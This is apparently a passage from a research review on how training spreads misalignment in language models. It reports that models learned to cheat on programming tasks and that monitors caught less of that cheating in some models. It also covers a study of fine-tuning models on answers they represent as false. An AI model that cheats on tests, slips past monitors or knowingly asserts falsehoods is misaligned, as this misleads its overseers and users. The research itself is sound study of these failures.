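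Results were similar for programming tasks that a policy could pass by cheating. In one test, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on held-out tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. Adding a reward for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

### Whether the model knows the answer is wrong

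A grader that prefers incorrect answers rewards false statements, and it may also train the policy to say things that the policy represents as false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tried to separate these effects with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers and uses no grader.

They first had Qwen3.6-27B write increasingly wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each level. On unrelated questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest arithmetic errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The answers all came from the same pool of questions, but sorting them by wrongness could have put different questions in different levels, so the prompts were not strictly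 fixed. More extreme errors are also harder to believe, so this experiment can't show whether disbelief or wrongness itself caused the increase.

The second part comes closer. For each of 12 recent facts, the researchers built three sets of training examples. The first stated the true outcome. The second came from a model instructed to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The third stated the same false outcome as part of a coherent story in which it was true. The two false sets used the same question templates and had similar lengths, and the researchers removed the instructions before training.

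The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. To measure belief, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a probe that uses the model's internal activations to score how true a statement looks. The more the true fact still outscored the false one after training, the more misaligned the model became. For the examples written under instructions to assert the falsehood, the correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another.

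This suggests that falsehood alone is not enough to produce the effect, and that much of it comes from the conflict with what the model still represents as true. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the wording of the two false sets differed enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart, and text written under instructions to hide a falsehood may show signs of that aim. But filters for harmful content flagged almost none of either set, so explicit harm in the examples is an unlikely explanation.

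In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the same grader can reward either honest mistakes or deliberate ones. A grader that prefers incorrect answers reinforces existing mistakes on problems the model usually gets wrong, but on problems it usually gets right, the model has to learn to fail. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, learning to fail should spread more misalignment, and Shao and colleagues' wrong-label grader, which rewards the model's own most common mistakes, should spread little. Shao and colleagues measured only mathematics, so their results don't show whether this is true.

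Researchers could run a test with fixed prompts on two copies of a model, first teaching one copy a set of false facts through a coherent story. The same grader would then reward both copies for stating those facts in answer to the same questions. If misalignment grew more in the copy that had not learned the story, the reward alone could not explain the difference.
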